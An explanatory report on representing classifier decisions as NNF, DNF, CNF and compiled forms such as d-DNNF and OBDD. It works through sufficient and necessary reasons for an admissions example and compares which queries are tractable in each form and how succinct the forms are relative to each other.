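# Explaining Model Decisions in NNF, DNF and CNF: How Compact Each Form Is and What Can Be Computed From It

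## What are NNF, DNF and CNF, and what do they say about a model's decision?

Negation normal form (NNF), disjunctive normal form (DNF) and conjunctive normal form (CNF) are standard ways of writing formulas in propositional logic, which uses "and", "or" and "not" to combine statements that are either true or false. They are useful in explainable AI because many classifiers (programs that sort inputs into classes, such as "admit" and "reject") are equivalent to a formula that is true for every input the classifier admits and false for every other input. We can then use logic to answer a question such as "why did the model admit this applicant?" and can prove that the answer is correct.

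A formula can be written in many equivalent ways, though, and these differ greatly in length and in how much work it takes to get an answer from them.

### One rule in three forms

Suppose an office building lets a visitor in if she has a badge (b) and either belongs to the staff (s) or has both an appointment (a) and a host (h). Each of these conditions, or its negation, is a *literal*: "has a badge" is one and "has no badge" is another. Literals joined by AND make a *term*, and literals joined by OR make a *clause*. With ∧ for AND, ∨ for OR and ¬ for NOT, the rule as just worded is

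b ∧ (s ∨ (a ∧ h)).

This is in NNF, which allows AND and OR to nest as deeply as one likes but lets NOT stand only in front of a single variable. So ¬(a ∧ h) is not in NNF, while the equivalent ¬a ∨ ¬h is. DNF is stricter. It is an OR of terms, and here it comes to

(b ∧ s) ∨ (b ∧ a ∧ h).

CNF is an AND of clauses:

b ∧ (s ∨ a) ∧ (s ∨ h).

The same people get in under all three formulas. The DNF lists the ways to get in, any one of which is enough. The CNF lists requirements, and a visitor must meet every one to get in.

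A formula's length is easier to measure if the formula is drawn as a graph. *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2002), which compares more than a dozen such languages, defines an NNF as a graph with a single root, AND and OR at the inner nodes, and literals (or the constants true and false) at the leaves. Its size is the number of edges. A node may have several parents, so a part that the formula uses in ten places needs drawing only once. Such a graph is often called a circuit. The paper gives the example of a function that is true when an odd number of four variables are true. Its graph splits the variables into two pairs and checks whether exactly one pair has an odd number of true variables, which takes 30 edges and a height of four. DNF and CNF are flat NNFs, with a height of at most two. Written as a DNF, the same function needs eight terms of four literals each, which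 makes 40 edges.

### Implicants and implicates

The same decision can be written as different DNFs or different CNFs. For example, adding the term b ∧ s ∧ a to the building's DNF doesn't change who gets in, because staff with badges already do. We need the following notions to define a unique list of terms or clauses.

An *implicant* of a formula is a term that guarantees that the formula is true. Both b ∧ s and b ∧ s ∧ a are implicants of the building rule. An implicant is *prime* if removing any literal stops it from being an implicant, so b ∧ s is prime, but b ∧ s ∧ a is not, because a can be removed. Dually, an *implicate* is a clause that follows from the formula. Everyone who gets in has a badge, so b ∨ h is an implicate of the rule. It is not a prime implicate, because b also follows from the rule.

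The DNF that lists exactly the prime implicants of a formula is called IP, and the CNF that lists exactly its prime implicates is called PI. Confusingly, a "PI-explanation" in this literature is a prime *implicant*. The DNF and CNF given above for the building are already in IP and PI form, but not every DNF or CNF is, as the next example will show.

### From a model to a formula

A formula is easy to read off a decision tree. Each path from the root to a leaf marked "admit" gives a term, the AND of the tests along it, and the OR of those terms is a DNF for everyone the tree admits. This also works for numeric features. A tree compares age with only a few thresholds, so one can treat each interval between them as a value.

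The tutorial *Logic for Explainable AI* (Darwiche, 2023) gives a less obvious example. A naive Bayes classifier uses the results of three medical tests to compute the probability that a patient is pregnant, and answers yes if the probability is at least 0.90. Although the classifier computes with probabilities, three yes-or-no tests allow only eight different inputs, so its decisions fit in a table with eight rows, and a formula can match them exactly. With many features, the table is too large to fill in row by row, and producing the formula (called compiling) takes methods that depend on the kind of model. Researchers have such methods for Bayesian networks, random forests and some neural networks.

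This extra work makes it possible to guarantee that the explanations are correct. The better-known alternative is to treat the model as a black box and observe its outputs for different inputs. Zhang and Darwiche (2026) point out in *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers* that black-box methods can handle larger models, but their explanations are approximate and carry no hard guarantee.

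### Luna's application

Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, illustrate their theory with a classifier for university admissions. It has five features: the applicant passed the entrance exam (e), is applying for the first time (f), has good grades (g), comes from a rich hometown (r) and has work experience (w). In nested form the classifier is

[e ∧ ((f ∧ (g ∨ w)) ∨ (¬f ∧ r))] ∨ (g ∧ r ∧ w).

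So a first-time applicant who passed the exam needs good grades or work experience, and a repeat applicant who passed it needs to come from a rich hometown. An applicant who failed the exam needs good grades, work experience and a rich hometown. The classifier admits 12 of the 32 possible applicants.

Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, write the same classifier as a CNF:

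(e ∨ g) ∧ (e ∨ r) ∧ (e ∨ w) ∧ (f ∨ r) ∧ (¬f ∨ g ∨ w).

Checking the two formulas against each other is quick, even though they look unrelated. If e is true, the first three clauses hold automatically, and the last two require r for repeat applicants and g or w for first-time applicants. If e is false, the first three clauses require g, r and w, which also satisfy the last two.

Their applicant Luna has every one of the five features except f: she has applied before. The classifier admits her. Why?

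One answer is that she passed the exam, has good grades and comes from a rich hometown. Anyone with those three features gets in, whatever the other two are, and no two of the three would do. This is a *sufficient reason*: a minimal part of the input that guarantees the decision. Luna has four of them:

- e ∧ g ∧ r
- e ∧ r ∧ w
- e ∧ ¬f ∧ r
- g ∧ r ∧ w

Another answer is that she comes from a rich hometown. If that alone changed, the classifier would reject her, because the clause f ∨ r would be false. This is a *necessary reason*, a minimal part of the input that one can change to change the decision. A necessary reason may involve several features. The exam and the good grades together form one, e ∨ g, since Luna would still be accepted if either one changed, but not if both did.

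Luna's hometown appears in all four of her sufficient reasons. If an admissions office ought to ignore hometown, then her admission is biased by the test that Darwiche and Hirth prove. This means the decision would be different for someone who differs from her only in hometown.

That test needs every sufficient reason, which is where the IP form earns its keep. The admissions classifier has six prime implicants, but four of them make a perfectly good DNF:

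(e ∧ f ∧ g) ∨ (e ∧ f ∧ w) ∨ (e ∧ ¬f ∧ r) ∨ (g ∧ r ∧ w).

The missing terms, e ∧ g ∧ r and e ∧ r ∧ w, are redundant for classifying people, because another term covers every applicant they cover, whether or not she is a first-time applicant. But they are needed for explaining decisions. The short DNF contains only two of Luna's four reasons, and one of the two it lacks is about her exam, grades and hometown. The five-clause CNF is incomplete in the same way, since it omits g ∨ r ∨ w, a prime implicate of the classifier.

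A sufficient reason is a fact about the model, and it can reveal a weakness in the model. Darwiche's tutorial gives the example of a neural network that tells handwritten zeros from ones in images of 16 by 16 pixels. For one image of a zero, three white pixels out of the 256 are a sufficient reason for the network's decision. The network therefore classifies any image with those three pixels white as a zero, including images that no person would take for a digit.

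The papers also use other names for sufficient and necessary reasons. According to Zhang and Darwiche, sufficient reasons were first called PI-explanations and later also abductive explanations, while necessary reasons correspond to contrastive explanations when the classifier has two classes. The meaning of "necessary reason" has also changed. Darwiche and Hirth used it in 2020 for a decision's only sufficient reason, but this report uses the sense that Darwiche and Ji introduced in 2022. This newer sense needs some care when features have more than two values, because there are then several ways to change a feature, and only some of them may flip the decision.

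### Three things that one can write down

The admissions example contains three different objects, and claims about "short explanations" are easy to misread unless one knows which of them is meant.

The *class formula* describes one whole class of the classifier. It is satisfied by exactly the inputs in that class, so it is the same for Luna as for everyone else admitted.

The *complete reason* belongs to one decision. For Luna it is

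r ∧ (e ∨ g) ∧ (e ∨ w) ∧ (¬f ∨ g ∨ w),

a formula that mentions only features as Luna has them and that sums up everything about her that could have triggered the decision. (How to get it from the class formula is a matter for later.) Its prime implicants are her four sufficient reasons, and its prime implicates, which are simply the four clauses shown, are her necessary reasons. Nine of the 12 admissible applicants satisfy it. The other three are first-time applicants without a rich hometown who passed the exam and have good grades, work experience or both. The classifier admits them too, but whatever they share with Luna would not be enough to admit anybody.

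A *single explanation* is one term, such as e ∧ g ∧ r, or one clause, such as e ∨ g. An applicant would probably receive one of these in a letter. It can be very short even when the complete reason is long. The list of single explanations can also be enormous when the complete reason is compact. The class formula and the complete reason can each be written in any of the normal forms, and they need not use the same one.

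### Size, time and the question of the whole

Five features are few enough to work through by hand. With more features, it matters how fast the size of a formula, or the time for a computation, grows with the number of features n. Growth is *polynomial* if some fixed power of n, such as n³, bounds it, and *exponential* if it grows like 2ⁿ. Going from 30 features to 60 multiplies n³ by eight and 2ⁿ by about a billion. Computer scientists therefore treat polynomial growth as the rough limit of what is feasible.

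They also sort yes-or-no questions by difficulty:

- P contains the questions that a computer can settle in polynomial time.
- NP contains those where a "yes" has a short proof that is quick to check, as with "can this formula be true?", where one satisfying input proves the point.
- coNP contains those where a "no" has such a proof, as with "is this formula always true?", where one counterexample is enough.
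- The polynomial hierarchy stacks further levels on top of these for questions that alternate "is there" and "for every", such as "are there three of Luna's features that guarantee her admission for every setting of the others?"

The hardest questions in NP and coNP are called complete for their class. Most researchers believe that these questions lie outside P, but nobody has proved it. Many theorems in this field therefore include a condition such as "unless P = NP" or "unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses". A collapse would mean that the hierarchy's levels are the same.

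The complexity of a question about a classifier can depend on the form of its formula. With a DNF, we can tell immediately whether the classifier admits anyone, since any single term describes somebody who gets in. The same question is NP-complete for a CNF, as Darwiche and Marquis (2021) recall in *On Quantifying Literals in Boolean Logic and Its Applications to Explainable AI*. Whether the classifier admits everyone is easy to determine from a CNF but coNP-complete for a DNF.

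A plain list of the 12 admissible applicants avoids the difficulty, since it is itself a DNF and almost any question about the classifier is easy to answer from it. But adding a sixth feature that the classifier ignores doubles the list to 24 entries, while the nested formula stays the same. An unrestricted NNF can be very compact, and for that reason checking whether it is ever true may take exponential time. Everything that follows involves this trade-off between compactness and ease of reasoning, because a form that is easy to reason with may be too long to write down.

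*Dsat* (2026) presents a solver for logic with many-valued variables and tests it on random forests. The test converts the forests' class formulas from NNF circuits to CNFs, because explanations are easier to compute from a CNF. The conversion works from the leaves of each circuit upwards. At an AND it collects the clauses of the parts, but at an OR it has to combine every clause of one part with every clause of the other, so two parts with 20 clauses each can yield 400. Much of the solver's work is removing clauses that others make redundant before the formula grows too large.

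In the *Map*, Darwiche and Marquis recommend identifying the operations an application needs, then choosing the most compact language that supports them all in polynomial time. This is good advice for programs, but people also read explanations, and they warn that the most powerful languages in the paper are not suitable for people to write or interpret directly.

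## Which questions can be answered quickly from each form?

Following that advice requires a list of the operations an application might need. Darwiche and Marquis provide one, made up of *queries*, which extract information from a formula without changing it, and *transformations*, which produce a new formula from existing ones. They then work out which of these operations a computer can carry out in polynomial time on each form. The time is polynomial in the size of the formula, so an operation that counts as quick can still be impractical on a very large formula.

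### Eight questions about a classifier

Suppose we have a formula for the applicants whom a classifier admits. Logicians call an input that makes a formula true a *model* of the formula, which has nothing to do with models in machine learning. The eight queries then come to this:

- *Consistency*: does the classifier admit anyone?
- *Validity*: does it admit everyone?
- *Clause entailment*: does everyone it admits satisfy a given clause, such as "passed the exam or has good grades" (e ∨ g)?
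- *Implicant test*: does a given term, such as e ∧ g ∧ r, guarantee admission?
- *Equivalence*: do two classifiers make the same decision about every applicant?
- *Entailment between formulas*: does one classifier admit everyone whom another admits?
- *Model counting*: how many of the possible applicants does it admit?
- *Model enumeration*: which applicants are they? The list can be exponentially long, so a method counts as quick here if its time is polynomial in the size of the formula and the number of models together.

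Consistency and validity are on the list because they become interesting once we fix some of the features, and because other queries reduce to them. With no features fixed, we already know that a real admissions classifier admits somebody.

The list of eight queries does not include the simplest question, whether the classifier admits a particular applicant. This is easy to answer with every form in this section, by substituting her features into the formula and evaluating it. Marquis adds it as a ninth query, called model checking, in *Existential Closures for Knowledge Compilation*.

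### Five ways to change a formula

*Conditioning* fixes the values of some features and simplifies what is left. If we set f to false in the admissions formula, we get the classifier for repeat applicants,

(e ∧ r) ∨ (g ∧ r ∧ w),

which makes it obvious that none of them gets in without a rich hometown.

*Forgetting* removes features from a formula while keeping everything that it implies about the others. If we forget hometown, we get

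[e ∧ (¬f ∨ g ∨ w)] ∨ (g ∧ w).

This describes the applicants who get in with at least one of the two kinds of hometown. An office that doesn't yet know where an applicant comes from could use it to tell whether she can still get in.

*Conjunction* combines classifiers into a formula for the applicants whom all of them admit, and *disjunction* into a formula for those whom at least one admits. *Negation* turns the formula for admitted applicants into one for rejected applicants, which we need in order to explain a rejection.

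The number of formulas matters for conjunction and disjunction. Conjoining two DNFs means pairing their terms, and disjoining two CNFs means pairing their clauses, so the result is still of manageable size. But conjoining n DNFs with two terms each can produce 2ⁿ terms.

### The map

Three forms in the table below are new. A *DNNF* is an AND-decomposable NNF, which means the parts joined by any AND share no variables. A *d-DNNF* is a DNNF that is also *deterministic*, which means the parts joined by any OR can never be true together. An *OBDD* (ordered binary decision diagram) is a decision graph that tests the features in the same order on every path.

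The entries are Darwiche and Marquis's results from 2002. A tick means a polynomial-time method exists, and "hard" means none exists unless P = NP. "Long" means the resulting formula can be too long to write down in polynomial time, even if P = NP. "Same order" means the operation takes polynomial time if both OBDDs test the features in the same order, and is hard if they don't. A question mark means Darwiche and Marquis did not know the answer.

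| Operation | NNF | DNNF | d-DNNF | OBDD | DNF | CNF | PI | IP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | hard | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | hard | ✓ | ✓ |
| Clause entailment | hard | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | hard | ✓ | ✓ |
| Model enumeration | hard | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | hard | ✓ | ✓ |
| Validity | hard | hard | ✓ | ✓ | hard | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Implicant test | hard | hard | ✓ | ✓ | hard | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Model counting | hard | hard | ✓ | ✓ | hard | hard | hard | hard |
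| Equivalence | hard | hard | ? | ✓ | hard | hard | ✓ | ✓ |
| Entailment between formulas | hard | hard | hard | same order | hard | hard | ✓ | ✓ |
| Conditioning | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Forgetting one feature | ✓ | ✓ | hard | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | long |
| Forgetting any number | hard | ✓ | hard | long | ✓ | hard | ✓ | long |
| Conjunction of two | ✓ | hard | hard | same order | ✓ | ✓ | long | ✓ |
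| Conjunction of any number | ✓ | hard | hard | long | long | ✓ | long | long |
| Disjunction of two | ✓ | ✓ | hard | same order | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | long |
| Disjunction of any number | ✓ | ✓ | hard | long | ✓ | long | long | long |
| Negation | ✓ | hard | ? | ✓ | long | long | long | long |

The NNF column shows the trade-off most clearly. NNFs are easy to combine and negate, but none of the eight queries can be answered quickly from them.

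### DNF and CNF are good at opposite things

Checking consistency is trivial for a DNF, since satisfying any one term satisfies the whole formula. Checking validity is much harder, because the terms may cover every input together even though no single term does. For example, x ∨ (¬x ∧ y) ∨ ¬y is always true. A DNF is *not* valid if some input makes at least one literal false in every term. For each term, this condition is a clause made of the term's negated literals, and together these clauses form a CNF. The DNF is valid exactly when this CNF is inconsistent, and checking that is coNP-complete.

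Unlike a DNF, a CNF can be checked quickly for validity but not for consistency. The literals of a clause concern different variables, so some input makes them all false, and that input makes the whole CNF false. A CNF with even one clause is therefore not valid. Consistency is hard to check because an input has to satisfy all the clauses at once, and what satisfies one may violate another.

The two forms differ in the same way when we want to check an explanation. A term guarantees a CNF exactly when it shares a literal with every clause. In the admissions CNF,

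(e ∨ g) ∧ (e ∨ r) ∧ (e ∨ w) ∧ (f ∨ r) ∧ (¬f ∨ g ∨ w),

the term e ∧ g ∧ r meets the first three clauses with e, the fourth with r and the fifth with g. That proves that anybody with Luna's exam result, grades and hometown gets in. The four-term DNF for the same classifier is less helpful. None of its terms covers everyone with e ∧ g ∧ r, and one has to notice that e ∧ f ∧ g takes care of the first-time applicants and e ∧ ¬f ∧ r of the repeat applicants. With two cases this is easy, but in general it is as hard as validity.

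A DNF makes it quick to check a requirement, because a clause follows from a DNF exactly when it shares a literal with every term. Each of the four terms contains e or g, so everyone admitted has passed the exam or has good grades.

### Fix some features, then ask something simpler

These shortcuts depend on the flat shape of DNF and CNF, but there is a method that works for nested formulas too. Suppose we want to know whether everyone admitted satisfies e ∨ g. If not, the classifier admits someone who has neither. So we condition the formula on ¬e ∧ ¬g and ask whether the result is consistent. In

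[e ∧ ((f ∧ (g ∨ w)) ∨ (¬f ∧ r))] ∨ (g ∧ r ∧ w)

both halves become false, so there is no such person and the clause holds. If we try e ∨ f instead, what remains is g ∧ r ∧ w. This is consistent, and it gives us the counterexample: a repeat applicant who failed the exam but has good grades, a rich hometown and work experience.

The implicant test works the same way but checks validity instead of consistency. Conditioning on e ∧ g ∧ r leaves f ∨ ¬f ∨ w, which is always true, so the term guarantees admission. Conditioning on e ∧ g alone leaves f ∨ (¬f ∧ r) ∨ (r ∧ w), which is false for a repeat applicant without a rich hometown, so the exam and good grades are not enough to guarantee admission.

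Every form in the table permits quick conditioning, so the clause entailment row is the same as the consistency row, and the implicant test row is the same as the validity row.

Consistency tests can also be used to enumerate the models, which are the admissible inputs. The procedure adds one feature at a time. It extends each partial description found so far with the next feature, once set to true and once to false, conditions on each extension, and keeps those that fit at least one admissible input. At least one of the two always does, so every description kept can be completed to a model. With n features and m models, this takes at most 2mn consistency tests. For 50 features and 12 admissible inputs, that is at most 1,200 tests, whereas a table of all inputs would have about 10¹⁵ rows.

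### Why CNF and NNF fail the entry requirement

Compiling a classifier into another form can take a long time, and is worthwhile only if the result is then used to answer many questions. Darwiche and Marquis therefore require a *target compilation language* to have a polynomial-time test for clause entailment. They argue that a quick consistency test alone would not be enough, because nobody compiles a formula just to answer a single question.

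A clause with no literals is always false, so it follows from a formula only if the formula is inconsistent. A quick test for clause entailment would therefore also be a quick test for consistency, which is NP-complete for CNF. So unless P = NP, CNF has no quick test for clause entailment, and neither does NNF, since every CNF formula is also an NNF formula.

This requirement suits applications that derive consequences from a body of knowledge. It is less clear that it suits explanation. Someone who wants to check that three features guarantee an admission needs the implicant test, which is quick for CNF and hard for DNF, although DNF meets the requirement and CNF doesn't. (How to *find* such features, and from which forms one can do so quickly, is a separate problem.)

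Meeting the requirement doesn't make a language useful either. *Boolean Nearest Neighbor Language in the Knowledge Compilation Map* (2024) examines a language that gives each input the class of the nearest stored example. The language allows quick enumeration and quick tests for consistency, validity, clause entailment and implicants. But negation is its only quick transformation, and the paper concludes that the lack of quick conditioning in particular rules it out as a good target for compilation.

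### What AND-decomposability buys

In a general NNF, we cannot tell whether an AND is consistent by looking at its parts separately. For example, s and ¬s are each consistent, but s ∧ ¬s is not. AND-decomposability means that the parts of each AND share no variables, so inputs that satisfy different parts never conflict and can be combined. We can therefore check consistency in one pass through the graph, working up from the leaves. A literal is consistent, an OR is consistent if at least one of its parts is, and an AND is consistent if all its parts are.

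The nested admissions formula already has this property. So does every DNF, because the literals in a term concern different variables. Most CNFs don't. In the CNF for the office building, the clauses s ∨ a and s ∨ h both mention s. We can repair this by splitting into cases. If the visitor is staff, both clauses hold, and if she isn't, she needs both a and h. The conjunction of the two clauses therefore becomes

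s ∨ (¬s ∧ a ∧ h),

in which no AND repeats a variable. Darwiche and Marquis describe this as the basis for compiling CNF into DNNF. It also shows where the cost comes from, since two parts that share k variables can require 2ᵏ cases.

AND-decomposability also makes forgetting easy. To forget hometown, we replace every r and ¬r with "true". Without this property, the replacement could give a wrong result, because one part of an AND could require r while another requires ¬r, and no applicant could satisfy both.

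Validity stays hard, since every DNF is a DNNF and validity is hard for DNF. Counting does too.

### What determinism adds

To count the models of an AND-decomposable formula, we would like to multiply at every AND and add at every OR. Multiplying is correct because the parts of an AND share no variables. Adding is wrong if some input satisfies two parts of an OR, as the admissions formula shows. Luna satisfies both of its halves: she passed the exam as a repeat applicant from a rich hometown, and she also has g ∧ r ∧ w. We can remove the overlaps by making the cases exclusive:

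[e ∧ ((f ∧ (g ∨ (¬g ∧ w))) ∨ (¬f ∧ r))] ∨ (¬e ∧ g ∧ r ∧ w).

This is a d-DNNF for the same classifier, and we can count its satisfying assignments from the innermost part outwards. Of the four combinations of g and w, two satisfy g and one satisfies ¬g ∧ w, so three combinations qualify. Among applicants who passed the exam, a first-time applicant can have any of these three combinations with either value of r, which gives six assignments. A repeat applicant must have r but can have any combination of g and w, which gives four. An applicant who failed the exam must have g, r and w but can be a first-time or repeat applicant, which gives two. The total is 12, which is correct. The same arithmetic on the original formula gives 16 because it counts some assignments twice.

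We can check validity immediately from the model count, since a formula with n variables is valid if it has 2ⁿ models. If we know how common each feature is and can assume the features are independent, we can also compute the share of applicants admitted as quickly as we can count models, by multiplying and adding probabilities instead of counts.

Determinism on its own does not help us answer questions quickly. We can turn any CNF into a deterministic NNF in polynomial time by building a small decision graph for each clause and chaining the graphs together, so that an input that satisfies one clause goes on to the next. But a path through the chain may test the same feature several times and require contradictory values, so finding a path to "yes" does not show that any input can follow it.

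Determinism is also hard to recognise. Capelli, Choi and colleagues note in *A canonical generalization of OBDD* (2026) that deciding whether a given OR in a DNNF is deterministic is coNP-complete. Compilers avoid this check by producing formulas that are deterministic by construction. According to *A Distributed Framework for Compiling and Reasoning with d-DNNF* (2026), the leading d-DNNF compilers typically produce only ORs of the form "if x then this, otherwise that", whose branches cannot both be true.

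Requiring determinism makes forgetting and disjunction hard. If we forget x in (x ∧ α) ∨ (¬x ∧ β), we get α ∨ β, where α and β may overlap. A quick way to restore determinism here would let us combine any two d-DNNFs by OR in polynomial time, which Darwiche and Marquis show is impossible unless P = NP.

### If an estimate will do

The table covers exact counts, but approximate counts can be easier to compute. *Tractable Circuits in Database Theory* (Amarilli and Capelli, 2024) explains that exact counting is #P-complete for both DNF and CNF (#P is the class of counting problems that corresponds to NP). But for a DNF, a randomised method can estimate the number of models to within any chosen percentage, with high probability and in polynomial time. *#CFG and #DNNF admit FPRAS* (2024) proves the same for DNNF. So determinism matters less if we only want to know roughly what share of applicants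 the classifier admits.

For CNF, by contrast, Amarilli and Capelli report that even a very rough estimate of the number of satisfying assignments is NP-hard, and that this holds even for CNFs without negation whose clauses have at most two literals. Apart from redundant clauses, such a CNF is already a list of its own prime implicates, so PI doesn't help either. For example, someone with the complete list of requirements for admission may still have no quick way to estimate how many people meet them.

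### OBDD, PI and IP

Each node of an OBDD tests one feature X and leads to subgraph α if X is true and β if it is false, so the node represents (X ∧ α) ∨ (¬X ∧ β). The OR is deterministic because X cannot be both true and false. The ANDs are decomposable because no path tests X twice, so X does not appear in α or β. Every OBDD is therefore a d-DNNF, and any query that can be answered quickly from a d-DNNF can also be answered quickly from an OBDD.

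Fixing the order of the tests makes more questions quick to answer. For a given order, each classifier has exactly one smallest OBDD, so we can check whether two classifiers are equivalent by reducing both diagrams and seeing whether they are the same. We can negate an OBDD by swapping the labels "yes" and "no" at the ends of the paths, and two OBDDs with the same order are easy to conjoin. We can therefore check whether a retrained classifier still admits everyone the old one admitted by conjoining the old classifier with the negation of the new one. It does exactly when the result is inconsistent. If the two OBDDs use different orders, this check becomes coNP-complete, although checking equivalence is still quick.

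OBDDs take more space than d-DNNFs, and this matters in practice. *d-DNNF Modulo Theories* (2026), which extends these languages to formulas with conditions from a theory such as arithmetic, compiled substantially more of its test instances into d-DNNF than into OBDD, and in much less time. Capelli and colleagues propose a compromise, the tree decision diagram, which arranges the features in a tree instead of a line. It is more succinct than an OBDD but keeps the same quick operations, and one can check its version of determinism in polynomial time.

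PI and IP support nearly as many of the queries, but they do so by listing the answers in advance. A clause follows from a PI formula exactly when it contains one of the listed clauses. To test whether one PI formula entails another, we check whether each clause of the second follows from the first. Two PI formulas are equivalent if their lists are the same. IP works the same way with terms.

A list of prime implicates is easy to consult but hard to update. Darwiche and Marquis give an example that combines one clause, p₁ ∨ ... ∨ pₖ, with a set of clauses ¬pᵢ ∨ qᵢⱼ, where each pᵢ has m different q's. The single clause has 1 prime implicate and the set has mk, but together they have (m + 1)ᵏ + mk. For k = 10 and m = 9, adding the single clause increases the list from 90 prime implicates to more than ten billion.

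### The open cells and the negation of d-DNNF

Darwiche and Marquis left open whether one can test d-DNNFs for equivalence in polynomial time, and whether one can negate them in polynomial time.

*Boolean Nearest Neighbor Language in the Knowledge Compilation Map* still has a question mark for equivalence in its version of the table. A randomised polynomial-time test has been available since 2002, so this gap matters less than it seems to. But no one has found a quick method that never errs, or proved that none exists.

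There is a partial answer for negation, covering only *structured* d-DNNFs. In these, the two parts of each AND must take their variables from the two branches below some node of a binary tree with the features at its leaves. *On the relation between structured d-DNNFs and SDDs* (2019) described negation as an open problem for this language. Vinall-Smeeth solved it in *Structured d-DNNF Is Not Closed Under Negation* (2024). For every n there is a function with a structured d-DNNF of size n whose negation has no structured DNNF smaller than about n^(log n), even if determinism isn't required. This grows faster than any polynomial, so no quick method for negation can exist, whether or not P equals NP. The paper also rules out quick methods for disjunction and forgetting.

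The proof uses communication complexity, the study of how much two people must tell each other to compute something when each knows only part of the input. Suppose the features are divided into two groups of roughly comparable size. A *rectangle* is a set of inputs formed by combining every setting from some list for the first group with every setting from some list for the second. If a function has a structured DNNF of size s, the inputs that make it true are a union of at most s rectangles for some such division. So it is enough to find a function that has a small structured d-DNNF but needs very many rectangles to cover the inputs that make it false, whichever such division is used. Earlier work had found a function that needs many for one particular division, and Vinall-Smeeth modified it so that it needs many for every such division.

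The lower bound doesn't apply to d-DNNF in general, because a d-DNNF may divide the variables differently in different places. The question still appears to be open for unrestricted d-DNNF. An application that needs negation can use the SDD, a stricter kind of structured d-DNNF that supports quick negation. *Proof Systems Based on Structured Circuits* (2026) points out that it is also quick to test whether one SDD entails another if both follow the same tree.

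We can answer many questions about rejected applicants from the formula for admitted applicants, without negating it. The number of rejected applicants is 2ⁿ minus the number admitted. A term guarantees rejection exactly when every admitted applicant violates it, which is a clause entailment query. For example, all admitted applicants satisfy e ∨ g, so failing the exam and lacking good grades together guarantee rejection. Similarly, we can check whether all rejected applicants satisfy a given clause by testing whether violating it guarantees admission. All of these queries are quick if the formula for admitted applicants is a d-DNNF. We need to negate it only when we want a formula for the rejected applicants to transform further.

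## How much longer can the same statement become in one form than in another?

Each tick in the table of operations applies only once we have the formula in the right form. A quick test for DNFs doesn't help if a classifier's DNF has a billion terms, so we also need to know how large a formula can become in each form.

### What "more succinct" means

Darwiche and Marquis use a definition that goes back to Gogic, Kautz, Papadimitriou and Selman in 1995. Form A is *at least as succinct as* form B if there is a polynomial p such that every formula β in B has an equivalent formula α in A with

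|α| ≤ p(|β|),

where |α| and |β| are the sizes in edges. A is *strictly more succinct* than B if this holds for A over B but not for B over A. If it holds in neither direction, the two forms are *incomparable*.

The definition only requires a small equivalent formula to exist, and finding one may still take exponential time. For example, every inconsistent CNF is equivalent to the constant "false", the shortest possible formula. But to make the replacement we have to know that the CNF is inconsistent, and deciding this is coNP-complete. Marquis therefore uses a separate notion, *polynomial translation*, for when an algorithm can also produce the equivalent formula in polynomial time.

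Negative results about succinctness are very strong because if no small equivalent exists, no algorithm can write one down, however long it runs. A single formula is not enough to prove such a result. The proof needs a family of formulas whose shortest equivalents grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the originals. The result describes the worst cases, so a particular classifier may well be short in both forms.

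### The order

In the table below, a tick means the form on the left is at least as succinct as the form at the top, and a cross means it isn't. An asterisk marks crosses that depend on the polynomial hierarchy not collapsing. Most entries come from Darwiche and Marquis's map, which *On Knowledge Compilation For Two-Variable First-Order Logic* (2026) still describes as the standard reference. Later proofs have settled some of the entries.

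| | NNF | DNNF | d-DNNF | OBDD | DNF | IP | CNF | PI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNF | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| DNNF | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ |
| d-DNNF | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗* | ✗* | ✗ | ✗ |
| OBDD | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| DNF | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ |
| IP | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ |
| CNF | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| PI | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ |

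All the ticks are easy to explain, because in each case the form at the top is a special case of the form on the left. NNF is strictly more succinct than everything else. Below it there are three chains, and within each chain every form is strictly more succinct than the next:

- DNNF, d-DNNF, OBDD
- DNNF, DNF, IP
- CNF, PI

CNF and PI are incomparable with every form in the other two chains. OBDD is incomparable with DNF and IP. The same is true of d-DNNF unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

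### A checklist with two ways to meet each item

Suppose an office has three requirements and accepts either of two documents for each. As a CNF, the rule is

(x₁ ∨ y₁) ∧ (x₂ ∨ y₂) ∧ (x₃ ∨ y₃).

A DNF has to list the combinations of documents:

(x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ x₃) ∨ (x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ y₃) ∨ (x₁ ∧ y₂ ∧ x₃) ∨ (x₁ ∧ y₂ ∧ y₃) ∨ (y₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ x₃) ∨ (y₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ y₃) ∨ (y₁ ∧ y₂ ∧ x₃) ∨ (y₁ ∧ y₂ ∧ y₃).

With n requirements, the CNF has n clauses and this DNF has 2ⁿ terms. For n = 20, the CNF has 20 clauses and 60 edges, while the DNF has 1,048,576 terms and about 22 million edges.

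Any DNF of this statement needs at least 2ⁿ terms. There are 2ⁿ possible applicants who bring exactly one document for each requirement, and the DNF needs a term that covers each of them. A term guarantees acceptance only if it requires at least one document for each requirement, and it covers an applicant only if she has every document it requires. The term that covers her must therefore require all n documents she brought. No two of these applicants brought the same n documents, so each needs a separate term.

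If we swap AND and OR, we get the dual result. The formula (x₁ ∧ y₁) ∨ ... ∨ (xₙ ∧ yₙ) has n terms, but any equivalent CNF needs 2ⁿ clauses. DNF and CNF are therefore incomparable. Darwiche and Marquis point out that the paired clauses are already in PI form and the paired terms in IP form, so even IP and PI, which have to include redundant entries, can be exponentially shorter than any formula of the opposite flat form. (Both families use each variable with only one sign, so a complete reason can look like either of them.)

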